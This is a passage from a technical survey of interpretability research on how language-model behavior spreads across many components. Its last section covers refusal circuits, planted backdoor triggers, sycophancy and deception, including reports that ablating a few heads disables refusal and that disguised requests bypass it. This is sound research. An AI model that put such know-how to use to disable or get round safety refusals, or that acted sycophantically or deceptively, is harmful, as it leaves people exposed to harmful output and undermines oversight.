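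Chen, Jin and colleagues collected 20 circuits for the indirect object task. Together these circuits used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that a task does not have a single underlying circuit. They distinguish this from backup behavior because they believe the alternative circuits are already active in the normal model, rather than becoming active only when another part fails.

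Their theoretical argument is that a large network has so many combinations of edges that many will add up to nearly the same result. For example, if 40 edges each add 0.1 to the margin, any ten of them give a margin of 1, and there are about 850 million ways to choose ten. All of these combinations would pass a test that only checks whether the margin is positive.

But this example contains only one mechanism, the addition of 40 small signals, so finding many passing circuits does not show that the model has many ways of doing the task. The removal results also don't fit two independent mechanisms. Ablating circuit A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance. If B worked independently in the intact model, it should have kept the behavior going, as the second input to an OR gate would. Either the few shared edges are essential, or B works only when the rest of the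 network is switched off.

The shared edges seem to matter. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were over 90% accurate on their own, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. These three form a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Without them, the accuracy of the published sets of circuits fell to an average of 52.3%. A search that excluded them found no circuit above 80% for the whole task, but it found accurate ones when it handled the two possible orders of the names separately.

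Head 7 in layer 10 normally lowers the logit of the right name, yet it is central to the three-edge circuit, which gets the answer right. A likely explanation is that the circuit keeps only the input that supplies the head's content and cuts the inputs that control where it attends. The head would then spread its attention fairly evenly over the prompt and lower a name's logit each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" would fall further, making "Mary" the circuit's answer. The circuit would therefore solve the task differently from the intact model.

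Removing any one of the three edges from the full model breaks this path, but accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Since removing one edge already breaks the path, removing a second must lower accuracy by breaking other paths that use the same edges.

Some of the variety among passing circuits also comes from using a lenient test. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when Edge Pruning only had to get the two names right, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every word.

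### One mechanism or several

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits that look different work differently. They used a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from uncommon to very common, and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

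The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for less common words were larger. But the model may still copy rare and common words in similar ways, because edges found only with one band also improved performance on the others. In all the models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal signals from a prompt in one band could also replace those from another without disrupting the computation. Repeated searches within the same band produced different circuits too, so much of the variation came from the search.

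To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing when given another. Ablations confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different components in six of the trained models, and in those six the circuits differed in both their edges and their function.

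This is good evidence that different edges do not imply different mechanisms, but it does not refute Chen, Jin and colleagues. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not use a penalty to make their circuits differ, and they studied copying, which may rely on an unusually uniform mechanism. Their test could also miss a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was smaller than 1.3–2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They did not look for specialization at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

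Both papers imply that finding one circuit for a task doesn't rule out others, but they differ on whether the alternatives are separate mechanisms or different samples of the same one. The removals reported for circuits A and B can't settle this, because each also removes the 96 edges the circuits share. A more informative experiment would keep the shared edges and separately test the full model with the edges unique to A ablated, with those unique to B ablated, and with both sets ablated. If A and B are separate mechanisms joined by an OR gate, the behavior should survive the first two ablations and collapse after the third. If they are samples of one distributed mechanism, the damage should build up more gradually, and removing other edges with similar attribution scores should have a similar effect.

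A second experiment could use prompts on which A and B give different answers when run alone. If the full model contains both mechanisms, ablating the edges unique to A should move its answers on those prompts toward B's, and ablating the edges unique to B should move them toward A's. If the disagreements are only side effects of pruning, this pattern should not appear. Researchers could also transfer a signal such as "John occurs twice" from one circuit to the other, which should work if both use the same mechanism. Either experiment would need a control model trained to have two separate mechanisms that work on the same prompts. Otherwise, a failure to find two mechanisms might only mean that the test can't detect them.

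## Behavior carried by many weak contributions

An effect is diffuse when many components produce it together and each contributes weakly. In the previous section's example, 40 edges each add 0.1 to a margin. Any ranking of these edges is arbitrary, and a circuit of ten edges explains a quarter of the margin. Diffuse effects are the hardest case for explanations built from strong paths, because every contribution can fall below the cutoff.

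### What counts as diffuse

A set of components makes a diffuse contribution if ablating any one of them changes the margin by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, while ablating all of them changes it by much more than $\varepsilon$. The joint effect should be clearly larger than that of random sets of the same size from the same layers, because ablating enough components damages any network. The joint effect should also hold on prompts that the researchers did not use to choose the set.

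Components can look weak one at a time for other reasons. Suppose a model has an average margin of 2.0 and we ablate some or all of 20 components:

| Arrangement | One ablated | Ten ablated | All 20 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse: each adds 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Redundant: all are active, and any one is enough | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Backup: one does the work, and any other can take over | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
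| Noise: each adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, and the margin comes from elsewhere | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ablating half the set distinguishes a diffuse contribution from the other three arrangements. Researchers can tell backups from redundant components by looking at the intact run, in which a backup contributes nothing. Real networks mix these arrangements, and self-repair can hide part of a diffuse effect.

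Averaging over prompts can also make a behavior look diffuse when it isn't, since a component that adds 1.0 on one prompt in 100 has an average contribution of only 0.01. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the important neurons change a lot from prompt to prompt. For each prompt, the researchers selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores as the circuit. Neurons selected for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. When the researchers selected attention heads and whole MLP layers instead, the figure was 89%.

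### Measuring the spread

The cumulative share curve gives the share of the total that comes from the $k$ largest contributions. With the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ sorted from largest to smallest in absolute value, it is

$$S(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |c_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |c_i|}$$

The effective number of contributors summarizes the spread in a single figure:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

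It equals $n$ if all the contributions are the same size, and 1 if a single component does everything. Here are three sets of contributions that each add up to 2.0:

| Contributions | Needed for half | Needed for 80% | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 0.1 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 of 1.0 and 10 of 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 1 of 1.0 and 100 of 0.01 | 1 | 61 | 4.0 |

When one component supplies half the total, the effective number can't exceed 4, however finely the other half is divided, so it is a poor guide to the weak contributions. The 80% point of the curve is more useful. In the 12-block network described earlier, the 4,096 paths have an effective number of $1/0.58^{12}$, or about 690.

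Researchers use this curve when they prune attribution graphs by influence. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), keeping 95% of the total influence typically reduces a graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

Both measures ignore signs, so they count components that lower the margin along with those that raise it. They also treat contributions as additive, which is often wrong when the contributions come from interventions. On a set of exam questions, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) predicted the effect of changing several learned features at once. Adding up the single-feature effects left a residual of 0.64, where 0 would be a perfect prediction. Including interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 0.39.

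### The in-context learning circuit

The most detailed evidence on diffuse contributions comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which studies how models learn an arbitrary labelling rule from examples. A typical prompt has twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label such as "foo" or "bar", and ends with a new sentence and an arrow. If "foo" followed the pleasant sentences and "bar" the unpleasant ones, the right answer for a new pleasant sentence is "foo". Margins in this study are in nats.

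According to the paper, the models do this in four steps:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers, the writers, copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) to the label that follows it.
2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, attend from the final arrow to the labels with a matching class and copy them.
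4. The last layers turn the copied labels into logits, while about two dozen heads, the brakes, push against the most recently seen label.

In Qwen3 4B, the second step is fairly concentrated. Replacing the new sentence with one from the other class moves the margin by 1.33 nats, and two heads carry 40% of this change. The other steps are much more spread out. No single writer carries more than 5% of the effect of changing an example's class, and ablating six of the identified writers had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

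The readers fit the definition of a diffuse contribution well. Ablating the most important one lowered the margin by 0.09 nats, while ablating twenty together lowered it by 0.74 nats on new prompts. Ablating twenty random heads made almost no difference (+0.02). Ablating 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

The contrast is sharper in Llama 3.2 3B, where ablating any one of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 moved the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Ablating the 24 heads that looked most like brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats on new prompts, compared with 0.12 for random heads. That is an average of 0.08 per head, but only 17 of the 288 heads had moved the margin by more than 0.03 on their own, so the joint effect was probably larger than the sum of the separate ones. With six examples in the prompt instead of twelve, ablating the same number of brakes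 raised the margin by only 0.57 nats.

### Why the model uses so many heads

The paper's explanation is that a single head can't write a large enough signal. If head $i$ puts a share $m_i$ of its attention on the relevant labels, its direct contribution to the margin satisfies

$$|c_i| \le \frac{m_i\,\|W_{OV}^i\,\Delta v\|\,\|w\|}{\rho}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference between what the head reads at the two labels, $W_{OV}^i$ determines what it copies, $w$ is the direction that favors one label over the other, and $\rho$ is the scale of the final residual stream. In Qwen3 4B, no head wrote more than 0.2 nats directly. If heads supply the whole margin, a margin of 1.3 therefore needs at least $1.3/0.2 = 6.5$, or seven, heads. A *change* of 1.3 needs at least four, because a head's contribution can swing from +0.2 to −0.2.

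The actual numbers were higher. When the new sentence changed class, 14 heads in Qwen carried half of the change in the margin and 46 carried 80%. The first 14 contributed about 0.05 nats each on average, and the next 32 about 0.01. In SmolLM3 3B, 8 heads carried half of the change and 45 carried 80%.

These figures credit each part of the answer to the last component that wrote it, so they understate the contribution of the readers, which send much of their signal through later components. In a separate test, the researchers took an ordinary prompt and replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their values from a prompt with the opposite answer. This reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts. About a third of that effect went directly to the logits, and the rest passed through later heads and MLP layers. How concentrated a behavior looks can therefore depend on whether one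 credits the source of a signal or the last component to pass it on.

If limited output were the only reason for having so many readers, a few stronger ones should be able to replace the rest. The researchers tested this with three of the twenty readers:

| Change to the readers | Rare labels ("zorp") | Placeholder labels ("foo") |
|---|---|---|
| Double the output of three | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Ablate the other seventeen | −0.89 | −0.50 |
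| Ablate the seventeen and quadruple the three | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplifying the three readers recovered about half of the loss with rare labels and hardly any of it with placeholder labels. Multiplying their output by eight made the results worse. The researchers conclude that the other seventeen heads carry information that these three lack. Another explanation is that strong amplification pushes the network outside its normal range. Either way, the limit on output explains why the model needs at least seven heads, but not why it uses about ninety.

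Another weakly supported prediction was that ablating the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers would lower a margin of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

### Keeping only the identified heads

The researchers also ran a faithfulness test on Qwen3 4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. They kept the identified heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

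Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. The share ranged from 49% to 77%, depending on the type of label and the reference value. Keeping a random set of about the same size did little better than keeping no heads.

Some of the missing margin came from heads that had little effect when ablated one at a time. Of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. But ablating all of those layers' heads outside the 79 lowered the margin by 0.29 nats with rare labels, a quarter of the total, and by 0.16 nats with placeholder labels. The 0.29-nat drop is a net effect of about 0.0005 nats per head across roughly 600 heads. A search that ranks heads by their individual effects would almost certainly miss this contribution.

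Adding up the separate effects can also be misleading. Ablating the unidentified heads in layers 22 and 23 together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats with rare labels, although their separate effects added up to a drop of only 0.01. Ablating some of these heads alone had raised the margin, but it no longer did so once the others were gone.

The researchers then added 110 heads that they had found using prompts with real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food". The resulting circuit of 189 heads, 16% of the total, produced a margin more than twice that of the intact model. They describe the circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the remaining late heads no longer lowers the margin. But most of those excluded heads reduce the margin, so an accurate account of it must include many of them.

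The choice of reference value nearly made the test useless. When the researchers replaced heads' outputs with their averages on ordinary text, the margin fell to about −0.8 whether they kept the identified heads, a random set of the same size or no heads. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task prompts. Replacing about a thousand heads' outputs with them put the final position in a state unlike those the later layers normally receive, so the test could not distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

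A less obvious mismatch reversed one of the conclusions. The researchers at first took reference values from the next prompt in their data set, which often contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replaced heads still supplied information about the right answer. With placeholder labels, the 79-head circuit seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats. After the researchers matched the reference prompts properly, it performed 0.28 nats worse than the intact model.

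### Does behavior spread out in larger models?

Larger models often use more components for the same behavior, but those components can make up a smaller share of the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found more readers in the largest of four Qwen3 models than in the smallest. The strongest reader's effect fell from 22% of the margin in the 0.6B model to 15% in the 8B model.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent who did what in a sentence. The researchers ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, then counted how many they needed to cover 80% of the total effect. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which studied how models represent periods of time, found that the share of attention heads in the circuit fell as models in the Qwen3 family grew, which seems to point the other way.

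| Source | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* | 70 of 288 heads tested (0.6B) | 103 of 640 heads tested (8B) |
| *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* | 2.3 of 4 layers (0.4M) | 21.3 of 48 layers (355M) |
| *Time in the Residual Stream* | 9.8% of heads, or about 44 (1.7B) | 2.9% of heads, or about 46 (14B) |

The share falls in all three rows, while the number of components rises in two and barely changes in the third. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whether researchers report numbers or percentages. Someone who has to understand every component cares about the number. (*Time in the Residual Stream* also warns against reading too much into differences in circuit size, because its circuits depend on a chosen threshold.)

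The widest comparison, Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), covers 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. It examines how a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", affects its answer to another question about the same subject. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the difference in its second. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads carried the whole effect. In the two largest, ten heads carried only 28% and 40%. But ten heads are about 3% of the heads in the smallest model and 0.2% of those in the largest, so some decline is expected.

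Training also made a difference. Ten heads carried the whole effect in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, but only 41% of it in the instruction-tuned version, which is the same size. Mistral 7B showed a similar drop, to 52%.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3 models extract facts from a conversation. They ablated different numbers of important learned features and measured how much more the probability of the model's answer fell than when they ablated random features. In the 4B model, the difference was 0.70 with ten features and 0.72 with 100, so the first ten had nearly the whole effect. In the 8B model, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36, which suggests that the larger model spreads the task over more features. Some of the computation may also lie outside the features they traced, which cover only the MLP layers.

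Single neurons may matter less in larger models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than model size. The Pythia models give every head its own keys and values, while the Qwen2.5 models share them among groups of heads. To remove 80% of the ability to copy repeated text, Venkatesh had to ablate 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5 models of similar sizes. For recalling facts, one ablation was enough in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models needed 4 to 135.

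However, ablating a shared value disables several heads at once, so individual heads in the two families may not be comparable. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for both factual recall and the indirect object task was in the first layer. Ablating it may damage everything the model does, as ablating the first MLP layer does in GPT-2 small. Venkatesh's comparison with a random middle-layer head doesn't rule this out. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families had different training data. And behavior can be diffuse in models with shared keys and values, as it is in all three main models in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*.

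### What learned features leave out

Some weak contributions may be missing from a graph before anyone ranks its edges. Learned features usually come from sparse autoencoders, and whatever part of a model's activity the autoencoders fail to reproduce ends up in error terms.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activity predicted about half of it. This half probably includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers, the other half stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of features active at once stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on that half reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret.

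When Engels and colleagues left out either part, the model's predictions got worse roughly in proportion to that part's size. Bigger dictionaries alone may therefore never capture everything the model uses. Training them on a narrower domain can help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general ones, though more of that error was nonlinear.

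Sparse autoencoders can also miss features even when they reconstruct the data well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. In a simpler test where all features were equally common, three types explained about two-thirds of the variance, but one of these recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

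According to *RelP* (2025), about 100 features explain most of Pythia 70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas explaining even half of it takes about 1,500 neurons. But the 100 features are not enough on their own, because the feature circuits also include error terms, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that removing those in the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

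The size of the error is still a poor measure of how much it affects behavior. The same survey describes an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into a small part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Replacing the small part with another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder. So an autoencoder could explain over 90% of the variance and miss most of the behavior, or leave a large error that hardly affects behavior. It is also unclear whether the error consists of many weak signals or a few strong ones that don't fit the autoencoder's format.

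### When weak effects add up

Suppose 1,000 components each contribute nothing to the margin on average, but each contribution varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. If $\sigma$ is that standard deviation, $n$ the number of components and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them, the sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

This gives:

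| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 nats |
| 0.01 | 1.05 nats |
| 0.1 | 3.18 nats |
| 1 | 10 nats |

This is a calculation, not a measurement of any model. It shows that the importance of weak contributions can depend far more on whether they vary together than on the size of each one. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, but at a correlation of 0.1, their sum varies by almost as much as GPT-2 small's average margin on the indirect object task (3.56). That could reverse the answer on some prompts.

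Small correlations are also hard to detect pair by pair. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error for a single pair is about 0.03, so a true correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from noise, even though it more than triples the spread of the sum. It is better to add up the contributions on each prompt and measure how much the total varies across prompts.

We don't know how correlated the heads' effects on a margin are in real models. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.18 to 0.36 within layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but these were between the sizes of the heads' outputs. Two heads could be active at the same time and push the margin in opposite directions.

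### Many heads, one direction

Correlated contributions may have a simple common cause. A single shared factor that explains a tenth of each contribution's variance can produce a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. When the 1,000 contributions are added, their independent parts mostly cancel, so the shared factor explains 99% of the variance in the sum. An explanation could then describe that factor without listing every component.

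Armstrong found that the effect of the first answer was spread over many heads in the largest models, including a 72B model, but depended on one direction in the residual stream. Ablating that direction over a range of layers removed at least 83% of the effect in all 22 models. Ablating a random direction instead left at least 75% of the effect in the instruction-tuned models.

For each task, the writer heads in the in-context learning circuit all write along the same direction, which marks the class of a sentence. The models can't learn some rules from examples, such as those based on the third letter of a word. When the researchers added the direction by hand on prompts with such rules, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* therefore treats its groups of heads as circuits in the ordinary sense, and describes each group by what it reads and writes instead of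 naming one responsible head.

A shared direction can still leave out important parts of the mechanism. In one version of Qwen3 4B, Armstrong changed only the system prompt, which first told the model to answer as a survey respondent and then to act as a helpful assistant. The share of question pairs in which the first answer pulled the second the same way rose from 12% to 81%, and the same ten heads now had the opposite effect. Knowing the direction was not enough to predict this, because later heads responded to it differently under the new prompt.

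The direction may also affect more than one behavior. In two other Qwen3 models, ablating it reversed at least a third of the answers to single questions, where no earlier answer could influence them. Deleting the two shared directions that Wang found also caused damage well beyond copying.

The direction of some diffuse contributions is unknown. In the in-context learning study, the combined effect of the roughly 600 early heads remains unexplained. The researchers expected the early heads that mattered most for rare labels to attend to the labels and pass on their type, but the heads' attention patterns did not fit this.

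## Whether safety-relevant behavior runs through few components

Most of the circuits described so far handle grammar, names or copying. Researchers have also looked for the components behind refusals, responses to planted triggers, overstated confidence, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and deception. Some of the circuits they found are very small. These circuits mostly explain how a model switches to a particular response, and explain much less about how it recognizes the situations that call for it.

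### Refusing harmful requests

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request (recounted in Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, *What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026). *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes other work from 2024 that traced refusal to small groups of attention heads and neurons.

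Later studies found such directions in more models, but also found limits. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that in models that write out their reasoning first, interfering with the direction weakens refusal less reliably and damages general ability. In some of these models, the opening sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses, so a circuit for the first word of the final answer would miss much of the process. Different heads can also have opposite effects on refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies heads that support it, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of heads that work against it.

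A direction in the residual stream can come from few components or many, because the stream sums the outputs of all components. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) counted the components that produce the refusal direction in four models, treating each attention layer and each MLP layer as one unit. Intervening on 28–48% of the units that feed the direction weakened refusal 88–101% as much as intervening on the stream itself.

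Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is not diffuse, but their results support a weaker claim. The part they selected consists of 10 to 13 whole layers in each model, and a single layer can contain dozens of heads or thousands of neurons. These layers supply only 50–63% of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from components that each contributed too little for the search to keep. Intervening on the excluded components alone had almost no effect in two models, some effect in Mistral Small 3.2, and more in Qwen3 4B.

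Cheng and colleagues pushed three models toward or away from refusal and traced the effect through the later layers. Restoring 85% of the effect took about 10% of the edges in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen3 8B. The remaining edges restored almost none of it, so the effect is concentrated. Still, the circuits contain between 900 and 16,100 edges. They also begin at the layer where the researchers applied the push, so they leave out whatever the model did earlier to recognize a harmful request.

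Yu and colleagues found the smallest refusal circuits by training a mask to select heads and neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the damage was fairly specific to refusal.

They also found a circuit, with only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, that gave no harmful answers when it ran alone. But they scored it only on harmful requests, so this doesn't show that the circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A network that refused everything or produced nonsense would get the same perfect score. Similarly, a variant of their method completely stopped the response to a planted trigger but also reduced the model's score on math problems from 72.5% to zero.

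### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that someone has trained a model to respond to in a particular way. Yu and colleagues planted three triggers in versions of two models by fine-tuning each version on 1,000 examples, about 100 of which contained the trigger. They then looked for neurons whose removal would stop the planted response and leave other behavior alone. They counted each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including in attention layers. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the removal, on data from a different source than the training examples.

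| Trigger | Planted response | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Needless refusal | 100% → 0.4% (0.42% of neurons removed) | 99.6% → 5.5% (0.18%) |
| Short string of letters | Harmful answer | 96.1% → 5.5% (0.13%) | 89.5% → 6.3% (0.13%) |
| Poetic style | Wrong category for a news story | 100% → 30.1% (0.14%) | 100% → 6.6% (0.08%) |

The poetic trigger survived best in Llama. This would make sense if recognizing a style takes more components than recognizing a phrase, but Qwen shows no such pattern.

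For the fixed phrase, Yu and colleagues also found circuits that reproduced the planted response on their own and did not respond to normal prompts. These circuits were larger, containing about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. According to the paper's overlap figures, nearly all of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the cleaned model, which no longer responds to the trigger, although the paper describes the circuits as separate from the model's normal abilities. The neurons necessary for the response are therefore mostly different from those sufficient to produce it. The rest of the cleaned model may override the circuit, or the search may have assembled a mechanism that the full model doesn't use, as pruning did with the nonsense pronoun rule.

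Planted triggers may also be unusually concentrated because of how researchers plant them. Yu and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that restricts training to a small, simple change in the weights. A behavior that developed throughout a model's training could be spread across more components.

### Overstated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions and then had them rate their confidence from 0 to 99. No single number is the right rating, so the researchers measured the average logit of six high numbers minus the average logit of six low ones. They focused on wrong answers the models had rated highly. In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the wrong answer with the right one and kept the rest of the text.

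Faithfulness passed 70% with 2,000 to 3,000 edges and levelled off above 85%. Three thousand edges are less than 0.6% of the graph in either model, and ablating them removed 74–79% of the high-confidence signal. This circuit passes both tests reasonably well, unlike many others in this section.

The behavior looks less compact when one counts whole components. On one set of questions, the ten most important components in Qwen included nine of its 36 MLP layers. Ablating all ten lowered the confidence score by 8.5, although their separate effects added up to about 20.3. Their effects therefore overlap a great deal, and the individual scores overstate each component's contribution.

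### Sycophancy and deception

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice science questions, with or without a user's mistaken opinion about the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of attention heads carried the opinion to the end of the prompt, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Ablating them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

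Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same when the question had no answer options, when the user objected only after a first answer, and when the user described an answer without naming it. But only four remained when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the new heads appear to suppress the model's original answer. So two simple kinds of pressure can produce sycophancy through largely different heads.

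In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to agree with users for three different reasons, then tested eight directions in the residual stream for each. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as disabling the whole layer did. So a few directions can be enough to cause a behavior without being necessary for it.

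Some researchers look for components whose activity predicts sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared the 32 most predictive attention heads in Gemma 3 with the 32 least predictive, and found that the most predictive heads attend mostly to the later part of the conversation. But a head can predict sycophancy without causing it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* identified heads that sycophancy shares with lying, but Chen, Ying and colleagues suspect that these heads track whether a statement is true, because the study found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

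The evidence on deception is less informative about circuit size. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) locates influential components with zero ablation, the least trustworthy kind of ablation. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a stricter design. It selects the smallest set of heads that at least halves the probability of a deceptive sentence in a bluffing game, then tests the same set in four other settings and compares it with random heads. But a set chosen to halve a behavior can leave nearly half of it to other components, so the set's size doesn't measure the size of the whole mechanism.

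The clearest results on size are:

| Behavior | Source | Model | Selected part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a push toward or away from refusal | Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 8% of later edges | Faithfulness of 0.85 |
| Refusal | Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | Refusal almost disappears when ablated |
| Response to a planted phrase | Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42% of neurons | Response almost disappears when ablated |
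| Overstated confidence | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.6% of edges | 75–79% of the signal disappears when ablated |

### Switches and capabilities

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize it as harmful and then respond differently. A few components could be enough for the second step, which is a switch between complying and refusing. Recognition is a capability that has to cover requests about weapons, fraud or self-harm, in any language or wording, and there is no reason to expect the same few components to recognize them all.

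Suppose a model has 50 detectors, each for a different kind of harmful request, that all feed one switch, and each refusal has a margin of 3. Averaged over all 50 kinds, ablating the switch lowers the margin by 3, while ablating one detector lowers it by only 0.06, so a ranking would put the switch far ahead of every detector. If researchers tested only five kinds of request, a circuit of the switch and the five matching detectors would be perfectly faithful, and ablating it would stop every refusal, even though the circuit would lack the other 45 detectors.

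*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives evidence that, in real models, recognizing a topic is separate from determining the response. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of four models identified politically sensitive prompts with 94–99% accuracy, even on topics they had not been trained on. But the models responded very differently to such prompts, so knowing that a model recognizes a topic doesn't tell us how it will respond. Qwen2.5 7B produced propaganda 94% of the time, while GLM-4 9B gave accurate answers 88% of the time.

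Frank then looked for the link between recognition and refusal in Qwen3 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 2 2B. In each model, a head in the middle layers appears to act as a gate that starts the refusal signal, and later heads amplify it. In Qwen, the gate supplies less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads on that measure. A backbone built from the strongest direct contributions would leave it out, although disabling it weakened five of the six later heads tested. (Frank ran the test that identified the gate on only ten candidate heads, so others may matter more.)

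Even the switch involves more than one component. Human judges counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the normal Phi model. Disabling the gate left 32 refusals, while intervening on ten heads in different layers left 8. In Gemma, disabling a group of heads left 29 of 30 refusals.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is strongest in the middle layers. The change that accompanies refusal grows toward the late layers and is nearly perpendicular to that signal (the cosine between them never exceeds 0.10). A model can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well in several languages but refuse more consistently in some than in others.

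Recognition can also fail while the switch stays intact. When Frank presented requests in an unfamiliar form, the recognition signal fell by 66–88% in the three models, and the models no longer refused most of the requests. The switch was receiving much less of the signal it normally responds to. This result mainly concerns one type of disguise, so it doesn't show how often recognition fails in general.

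The attribution graph for the garbled malware request, described earlier, left a similar gap, since error nodes hid what had activated the refusal features.

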